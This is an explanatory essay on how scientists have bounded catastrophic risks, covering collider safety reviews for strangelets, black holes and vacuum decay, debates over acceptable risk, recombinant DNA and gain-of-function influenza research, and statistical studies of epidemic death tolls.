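The danger of a collision depends more on how concentrated its energy is than on the total amount. Busza and colleagues point out that a bat hitting a fastball involves more total energy than a collision between particles in any collider. Colliders concentrate their energy in a space no bigger than an atomic nucleus, and critics feared that this might produce a strangelet, a black hole or a change in empty space itself.

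A strangelet is a small lump of hypothetical "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. In 1984, the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If it is, a strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nearby nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop this process before it had used up all the matter around it.

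RHIC could start such a process only if strange matter were stable, very small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to reach other matter, the collisions produced strangelets, and strangelets were most stable with a negative charge. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel other nuclei. Busza and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely. Astronomers had found no sign of strange matter, and experiments at lower-energy machines, which should have been more likely than RHIC to make strangelets, had found none.

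A tiny black hole could in theory sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. Busza and colleagues discussed this possibility only briefly, because gravity between particles is so weak. They estimated a ratio that reaches 1 when something is dense enough to become a black hole. For a collision at RHIC, it was no more than 10⁻²².

Vacuum decay would be the largest disaster of all. Physicists think empty space has a structure and can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. The present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could push one point into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying the Earth and eventually everything else in its path.

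### What cosmic rays have already tested

Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some carry far more energy than any collider can produce. In 1983, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them in a natural-analogue argument that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay. If *N* similar collisions have occurred in nature without a disaster, the chance of disaster in each is unlikely to be much above 1/*N*. A collider that produces *n* collisions then has a total risk of at most about *n*/*N*.

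Busza and colleagues expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. They calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had collided about 10⁴⁷ times at RHIC's energy or higher, counting only collisions from which a bubble of vacuum decay would have reached the Earth by now. If iron and gold behave alike, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Gold and similar heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about 10 billion times rarer than collisions between two iron nuclei. Counting only those heavier collisions raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured how common such heavy nuclei are at these energies, so Busza and colleagues extrapolated from lower energies. But the bound would still be tiny even if their estimate were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

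The same argument is harder to make for strangelets, because a strangelet would have to slow down and settle into other matter, while a bubble of vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light wherever it started. Busza and colleagues looked first at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron in its soil. Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron about 10²⁸ times with enough energy to be relevant. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, which seems to put the risk from RHIC at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

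### Slow products and fast ones

This comparison's weakness is that a cosmic ray's collision products move faster than a collider's. When two similar cars crash head-on, the wreckage stays near the point of impact, but when a moving car hits a parked one, it pushes the wreckage down the road. In a collider, the beams meet head-on and may leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever it produces flies on at high speed. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop, so the Moon could have survived even if RHIC's strangelets were deadly.

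How much this weakens the argument depends on how fast strangelets usually emerge, which nobody knows. Busza and colleagues assumed that only one in a million relevant strangelets would survive on the Moon. They then worked out bounds for different assumptions about which collisions make strangelets:

| Collisions that make strangelets | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, including at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
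| Gold on iron, including at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, only at RHIC's energy or above | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, only at RHIC's energy or above | 1 (no limit) |

They took the smallest bound most seriously, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. But the more closely natural collisions resemble those at RHIC, the fewer there are to count. In the last row, the Moon has had only about as many useful collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years.

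In the same year, the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz sought a bound that would hold even if every strangelet came out slowly. If gold nuclei collided head-on in the space between the stars and produced a slow strangelet, it would drift until a new star swept it up, and would then convert the star to strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. They estimated that a typical star gathers material from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space. If *p* is the chance that one gold collision makes a dangerous strangelet, that volume would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A *p* above 10⁻¹⁹ would put strangelets in more than one star in a thousand, and astronomers would see more supernovas than they do. Multiplying 10⁻¹⁹ by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, the bound that Kent later criticised.

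This bound doesn't cover strangelets that last for more than a ten-millionth of a second but fall apart long before a star can form. They would have time to start growing in a laboratory, but in space they would decay harmlessly. The argument from the Moon covers such short-lived strangelets unless all strangelets come out of collisions slowly, in which case neither argument gives a limit.

Busza and colleagues admitted in their final version that, on these assumptions, there was "no entirely satisfactory totally empirical limit". They considered the assumptions highly contrived and relied on theory to rule them out. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways the bounds could fail, but agreed that these did not affect the theoretical arguments. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst about nitrogen and still show that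 the air would not burn, whereas assuming the worst at every step for strangelets leaves no limit.

### Black holes that do not evaporate

Busza and colleagues wrote in 1999 that a collider strong enough to make black holes was unrealistic for the foreseeable future. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances. By 2001, physicists were discussing black holes they might hope to study at the LHC. In 2003, a CERN safety group argued that any black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts.

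The physicist Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off particles and shrink, a process called evaporation. Nearly all physicists accept this result, although nobody has seen it happen. A black hole made at the LHC should evaporate in around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But a few physicists had suggested that some black holes might not evaporate, and the LHC's critics asked what would happen if the collider made one of these.

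Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, set out to show that the Earth would be safe even if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate. They first argued that he was right. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and they could find no law that would stop a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying.

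Next, they supposed that black holes were stable and asked whether cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a unit that physicists also use for mass), and the Sun could stop one of well over 100 TeV. The LHC could not make one heavier than 14 TeV. Since the Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, charged black holes must be harmless.

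A black hole with no charge is harder to rule out. If a cosmic ray made one of 14 TeV, its energy would be about 7,000 times its mass. It would fly through the Earth, hitting roughly one particle on the way, and the Sun could not stop it either. The LHC's black holes would usually be fast enough to escape the Earth too, but Giddings and Mangano assumed that some would be slow enough to stay. In that case, the survival of the Earth and the Sun under cosmic rays would not prove that the LHC's black holes are safe.

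To close this gap, they looked at stars dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star that packs about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is much denser. Cosmic rays hit both. If these collisions made stable black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly, the black holes would destroy such stars even faster, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs and neutron stars at least a billion years old.

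How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than usual. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the old stars should already have disappeared. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance.

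Giddings and Mangano used conservative assumptions. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They also assumed that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes. Strong magnetic fields can keep cosmic rays away from a neutron star, so they considered cases in which cosmic rays strike an unshielded companion star and produce black holes that then enter the neutron star.

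CERN's own review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied on several of these arguments and concluded that the collisions "present no danger". It also used new evidence about strangelets from RHIC, which had been running for several years. The particles RHIC produced matched simple models of heat and energy, which makes strangelets unlikely at the LHC.

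Four of the five reviewers, including Mangano, worked at CERN. CERN's governing council asked its Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. According to CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the committee set up a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and the full committee endorsed the panel's findings. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". His remark is a reason to want reviewers who had not already made up their minds, though it doesn't show that the physics is wrong.

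### What risk would be acceptable?

Dar and his colleagues put the bound at 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120. This is an upper limit on expected deaths, not a forecast. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable, because people normally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss and a far worse possible outcome.

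The weakest numerical bound that Busza and colleagues derived from the Moon allows far more deaths. Kent's abstract gives 60,000, which corresponds to a bound of 10⁻⁵, but his paper later gives the bound as 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would mean 120,000. The final version of the Brookhaven review supports the abstract's figure. CERN's best-known reassurance has a similar weakness. CERN said in 2008 that natural collisions on Earth had already matched about 100,000 LHC programmes. That record alone supports a bound of only about one in 100,000 per programme, although the evidence from stars is much stronger.

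Kent compared these bounds with the rules for radioactive waste in the United Kingdom. The regulator wanted the yearly risk of serious harm reduced to one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If one in a million is the most we should accept for killing about five people, the equivalent for killing six billion is

10⁻⁶ × 5/(6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The bound that Dar and his colleagues put on the risk, spread over ten years, comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. This is about two million times the 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent considered acceptable before counting future generations. If ten billion people could live on Earth at a time, for 100 years each, over the next billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives, a step Kent admitted was controversial, lowers the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²² a year.

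Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 2 × 10⁻⁸ bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply it by the global population. Others objected that Kent had left out the benefits of the research. Kent partly accepted this, but replied that physicists should then say that the benefits justify the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible. He was not persuaded that a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is around 10⁻⁹ a year. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that many more die of natural causes.

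The physicists' original claims about safety are harder to defend than their physics. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said that risk bounds Kent puts as high as one in 5,000 left a "comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed this language and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had by then approved RHIC on the basis of the first version. Their revised position, that theory alone showed the machine was safe, may well be right, but the public had heard a different argument.

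### Why survival is biased evidence

The natural-analogue argument has another weakness. As Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, people can only find themselves on a planet that survived, so our survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

This bias matters most for vacuum decay, which would give no warning and leave no observers in its path. Most of the evidence about strangelets and black holes does not depend on the observer's own survival, because a person on Earth can see whether distant stars are exploding or white dwarfs are missing.

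Tegmark and Bostrom found that the Earth's age could provide evidence that avoids the bias. In a simplified version of their argument, half of all habitable planets form five billion years after the Big Bang and half form after nine billion, and life takes equally long to develop on both. Suppose vacuum decay strikes any given place about once per billion years. The places where the later planets form must survive an extra four billion years before anyone lives there, and only *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%, would. Nearly all observers would then live on early planets. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would be very surprising if such disasters were common.

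They applied this reasoning to a model of when planets form. According to *Probing the Improbable*, they combined their limit on natural disasters with the Brookhaven review's comparison between cosmic rays and colliders, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² per year. The correction made the argument stronger, but by then RHIC had been running for five years with a gap in its safety case that none of the reviewers had noticed.

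### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, the philosophers and risk researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg treat such gaps as part of the risk. The risk stated in a safety report only holds if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* stand for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. The disaster can happen while *A* is true or while *A* is false, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

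P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report's argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

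One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and only the worst errors lead to retraction. An argument can fail because of a slip in the calculation, because the model leaves out something important, as it did at Castle Bravo, or because the underlying theory is wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.

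The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the bound the argument gives. The Brookhaven review also seems to contain an error in its treatment of black holes. Putting its stated mass and radius into its own formula gives a ratio of about 3 × 10⁻³³, not 10⁻²². This error overstated the danger, but one in the other direction could have gone unnoticed just as easily.

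Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg answer several objections. One is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk. This is possible, but if the stated risk is already one in a billion, there is far more room for the true figure to be higher than lower. Another is that no argument is certain, so no risk could be shown to be small enough. They reply that independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail. A third is that the formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. But nobody has suggested how it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

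They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that they are right and the risk is one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million (0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶), 100 times the report's estimate.

For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, which means a risk of disaster of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and conclude that CERN's review should not be the final word.

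That conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster if there is a flaw, which is probably very low. Even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, the Earth would be in danger only if extra dimensions existed in a suitable form and black holes failed to evaporate but still lost their charge. Since all of these would have to be true, an estimate below 0.15% does not seem especially bold.

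*Probing the Improbable* acknowledges that Giddings and Mangano's use of separate arguments also makes it less likely that they are all wrong. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But these arguments may not be independent. Kent warned that the bounds from astronomy rest partly on the same theories as the arguments they are supposed to support. One mistaken theory could therefore undermine several arguments at once, much as a power failure can disable every pump in a reactor.

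## Recombinant DNA and laboratory-made pathogens

In the early 1970s, biologists began joining DNA from one species to DNA from another. They had no natural record of many of the resulting organisms, whereas physicists worried about colliders could look at the effects of cosmic rays on the Moon. A bacterium that carries this recombinant DNA copies it every time it divides, so a harmful one that escaped could spread like an infection.

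The first fear about recombinant DNA was cancer. In June 1971, the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As he and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022), Pollack worried that the bacteria might give people cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of work. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first kind gave bacteria types of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy).

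### Asilomar

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Nobody there could calculate a limit on the harm. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that they did not know how likely the feared dangers were. Biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Experiments could answer these questions but might themselves be dangerous. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, said the benefits and hazards were locked in "concentric circles of ignorance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

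The conference agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to a guess about the hazard:

| Level | Guessed hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
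| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe harm to workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air, bacteria tested for inability to grow elsewhere |

Some of the guesses were based on what already happened in nature. If two bacteria naturally exchanged genes, an experiment that joined their DNA usually needed only minimal containment. Experiments with DNA from mammals and birds needed at least moderate containment, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The conference deferred a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

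These rules limited the chance of escape but not the damage an escaped organism could do. Using weakened bacteria limited the damage too, because a strain that cannot multiply outside the laboratory has a reproduction factor below 1 there, so any escaped population dies out. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that scientists test them before relying on them. They also called the scheme provisional and said its containment levels could go up or down as evidence arrived.

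### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out to test something close to Pollack's original fear. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents and is not known to infect people. Mice catch it easily and produce antibodies in response, so even a mild infection would be detectable.

They and their colleagues put polyoma DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked the mice for antibodies. They published the results in two 1979 papers in *Science*, both titled *Molecular cloning of polyoma virus DNA in Escherichia coli*. Living bacteria that carried the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect the mice. One arrangement of the DNA, carried by a virus that attacks bacteria, infected some mice after injection, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

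As a baseline, a companion study by Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, tested how well bare viral DNA infected mice. When injected, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus. Mice that ate it did not become infected. Putting a virus's genes into a gut bacterium therefore seemed to make them much less dangerous than they were in the virus.

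In *Nature*, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon (1979) questioned whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks. The tests covered one virus in laboratory strains of one bacterium. They could not show what would happen if a hardier strain took up the DNA, or if a gut bacterium started making a hormone or a toxin. They were good evidence against one route to disaster, which the people who feared it had described clearly enough to test.

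Biologists have since joined DNA from different species many times, and manufacturers have grown recombinant bacteria in huge tanks to make insulin since the early 1980s. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a wave of cancers to any of these bacteria. Pollack and Cobb now credit the debate with measures that let people use the technology safely. The safety record suggests that ordinary cloning is very unlikely to cause the harm feared in 1971. It is much weaker evidence about the experiments deferred at Asilomar and about organisms deliberately made more contagious, because scientists have done far less of that work.

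### The risk of an accidental pandemic

In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had done similar work. Supporters hoped the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an accident. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for this kind of research, often called gain-of-function, on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, according to its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016).

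Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. US laboratories had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would start uncontrolled spread ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of a pandemic between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory does the research.

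For the death toll, they multiplied the share of people infected in past flu pandemics (24% to 38%) by a world population of 7 billion and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. The higher rate comes from recorded human cases of H5N1. The expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many years with no deaths and a very few with an enormous number. (Their paper gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but this looks like a misprint for 20 million. Their own inputs give about 17 million, and only a figure of that size leads to an expected toll of 2,000.)

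Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be inaccurate. For example, it could be too high because most work of this kind takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, or too low because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He calculated that, with ten people working there, an infection followed by onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had also given an infection rate of about 1% a year per full-time worker, based on three infections in 634,500 hours of work at a US government institute. Per worker, the two estimates of the chance of spread differ by a factor of about two billion. The objections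 in the table come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2015 *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A lower starting rate of infection | about 700 | It counts everyone with access, however little time they spend in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
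| Vaccinated workers | about 3 | Many workers in the accident data were already vaccinated |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The accident data already reflect prompt treatment |
| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | The data support 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | Someone has to notice the exposure first |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to predict spread in people |

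The starting rate, the two factors of 100 and the factor of 10 together account for more than half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The starting rate is the largest single contributor. Fouchier used a rate of less than one in 70,000 per worker-year because none of the infections in the US data involved a virus. But the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/2,044, or about 0.15%. This is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with, so the data do little to rule out their figure.

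The other large factors depend on each other. Drugs and quarantine both fail if nobody notices that a worker has been exposed. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that vaccination alone makes an infected worker 1.7 times less infectious, the best guess that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite. The two factors of 100 would then cut onward spread by a factor of about 17, even if everything worked perfectly in the other nine cases. Fouchier wrongly treated the two factors as independent and multiplied them to get 10,000.

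Accidents can also bypass a laboratory's safeguards. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. In 2004 and 2005, laboratories in many countries received test kits containing a flu strain that had not circulated for decades. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among the small group of German workers it covered, but describes the general risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

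Fouchier has a point about precautions, since his laboratory was better protected than average and he reported no infections in a decade of transmission studies. He also argued that natural flu pandemics, which arrive about every 30 years, are far more likely than one from a laboratory. But he called his numbers conservative while admitting that nobody had measured how well most of the safety measures worked. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applies, the risk is about one in 10 million per year, roughly 3,000 times his estimate.

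They also disagreed about how dangerous an escaped virus would be. Fouchier thought a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread poorly in people and that H5N1's true fatality rate was far below 60%, because doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of large numbers of missed cases. They also argued that his point about ferrets weakened the case for the research. If only a quarter of the ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by a factor of four, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers. But health officials who used the results to choose which natural strains to fight would be wrong three times out of four.

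### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to make an independent assessment of the research's risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes a calculation much like those for reactors. The team used fault trees to estimate how often accidents would infect someone, then simulated whether the infection would escape local control and how far it would spread. In the simulations, even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents caused a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

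NIH also wanted the absolute risk, which might have settled the argument between Fouchier and his critics. Gryphon could only say how much riskier one kind of experiment was than another. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, attribute this to a lack of data. They found that human error was the main source of risk. A worker was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source that measured human error in a biological workplace, a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For everything else, they used error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

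The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, had been able to look up how often pumps failed. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national reporting system modelled on the one for aviation, and suggested spending $5 million a year on research and tracking.

### US policy in 2026

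The US government has since moved towards prohibition. On 28 July 2026, NIH announced a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy replaces one from 2024 and could apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. It bans research based on its possible outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and whether these could seriously harm society. Projects that might meet the definition can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent body. Researchers who break the rules can lose access to funding for up to five years.

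The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, welcomed the change. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) notes that the ban also covers mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. But even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

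Agencies have until November to explain how they will apply the policy. A ban doesn't require an estimate of accident rates, but reviewers will have to weigh the risks and benefits of borderline projects, and for that they need the kind of data Gryphon could not find.

### What stops an epidemic

If an accident did start an epidemic, the most dependable brake would be a shortage of people left to infect. If people who recover are immune, an epidemic whose reproduction factor starts at *R* begins to shrink once a share of 1 − 1/*R* has been infected. It doesn't stop there, because the people who are already ill keep infecting others. In the textbook model, the final share infected, *z*, satisfies

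*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*).

With an *R* of 1.5, the epidemic starts to shrink when a third of the population has had the disease, but it eventually infects 58%. With an *R* of 2, the two figures are 50% and 80%, and with an *R* of 5 they are 80% and more than 99%. The formula does not predict how many of those infected will die.

Real flu pandemics have infected fewer people than this model predicts. Most estimates of their *R* are between 1.5 and 2, but Lipsitch and Inglesby put the share of people infected at only 24% to 38%. Some people probably had partial immunity from earlier strains, and many changed their behaviour. Casagrande notes that a virus's biology determines only part of *R*, because people may respond differently to different outbreaks. In his team's simulations, a more contagious pandemic flu caused few extra deaths unless people could keep up measures such as social distancing,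 because without those measures even a less contagious virus reached most of the people it could.

Fear of infection usually makes people more careful, but only once they know about the threat. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981, because infected people can feel well for years. The virus has since killed more than 40 million people. People also tire of precautions, and some cannot afford to stay at home, so changes in behaviour can slow an epidemic without ending it.

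A more disputed idea is that very deadly diseases limit themselves, because a host that dies quickly has less time to infect others. The best-known evidence comes from the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, but most of these still killed well over half the rabbits they infected. The virus later became more virulent again as the rabbits evolved resistance.

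The trade-off between transmissibility and lethality also depends on when in the illness a disease spreads. If most transmission happens before people become seriously ill, as with COVID-19, killing the host later does little to reduce the virus's spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that it is "certainly not a law of nature" that a more transmissible virus is less lethal. Even where the trade-off exists, milder strains take time to evolve, and the first wave could be over before they become common.

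A disease can wipe out a whole species, especially if it also lives in another species that survives it. Scheele and colleagues (2019, *Science*) linked a fungal disease to the decline of 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct, though other scientists have disputed the count. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than any of these amphibians, and can isolate themselves and make vaccines. These advantages make human extinction less likely, but they don't set an upper limit on the damage a disease could do.

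### How large past epidemics were

Another way to look for a limit is to study past epidemics. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) collected death tolls for 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The distribution they fitted to these tolls is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite average, which means the average recorded toll is of little use in predicting the next one.

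The true average can't be infinite, since an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale. If *Y* is the death toll, *L* the smallest toll they count and *H* the world's population, they replace *Y* with

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)).

With a population of 8 billion and a very small *L*, a toll of 80 million becomes 80.4 million, which is hardly a change. But 4 billion becomes about 5.5 billion, and a toll of 99% of humanity becomes about 37 billion. Because *Z* grows without limit as *Y* approaches the whole population, they can fit a standard heavy-tailed distribution to *Z* and then convert the results back. This gives a finite "shadow" average that allows for epidemics larger than any on record. Many ancient death tolls are little more than guesses, so they also repeated the analysis with randomly altered figures and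 with some epidemics left out, and found that the tail was just as heavy.

Marco Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used records from 1600 onwards and instead measured each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world's population and by how long it lasted. They also found a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding a given intensity fell roughly as that intensity to the power −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the average intensity would again be infinite.

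"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics", a 2021 paper, estimates that a person has about a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime. It also estimates that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could rise up to threefold in the coming decades as more diseases pass from animals to people. It finds that the number of epidemics per year has varied greatly over the centuries, so a single long-run rate could be misleading.

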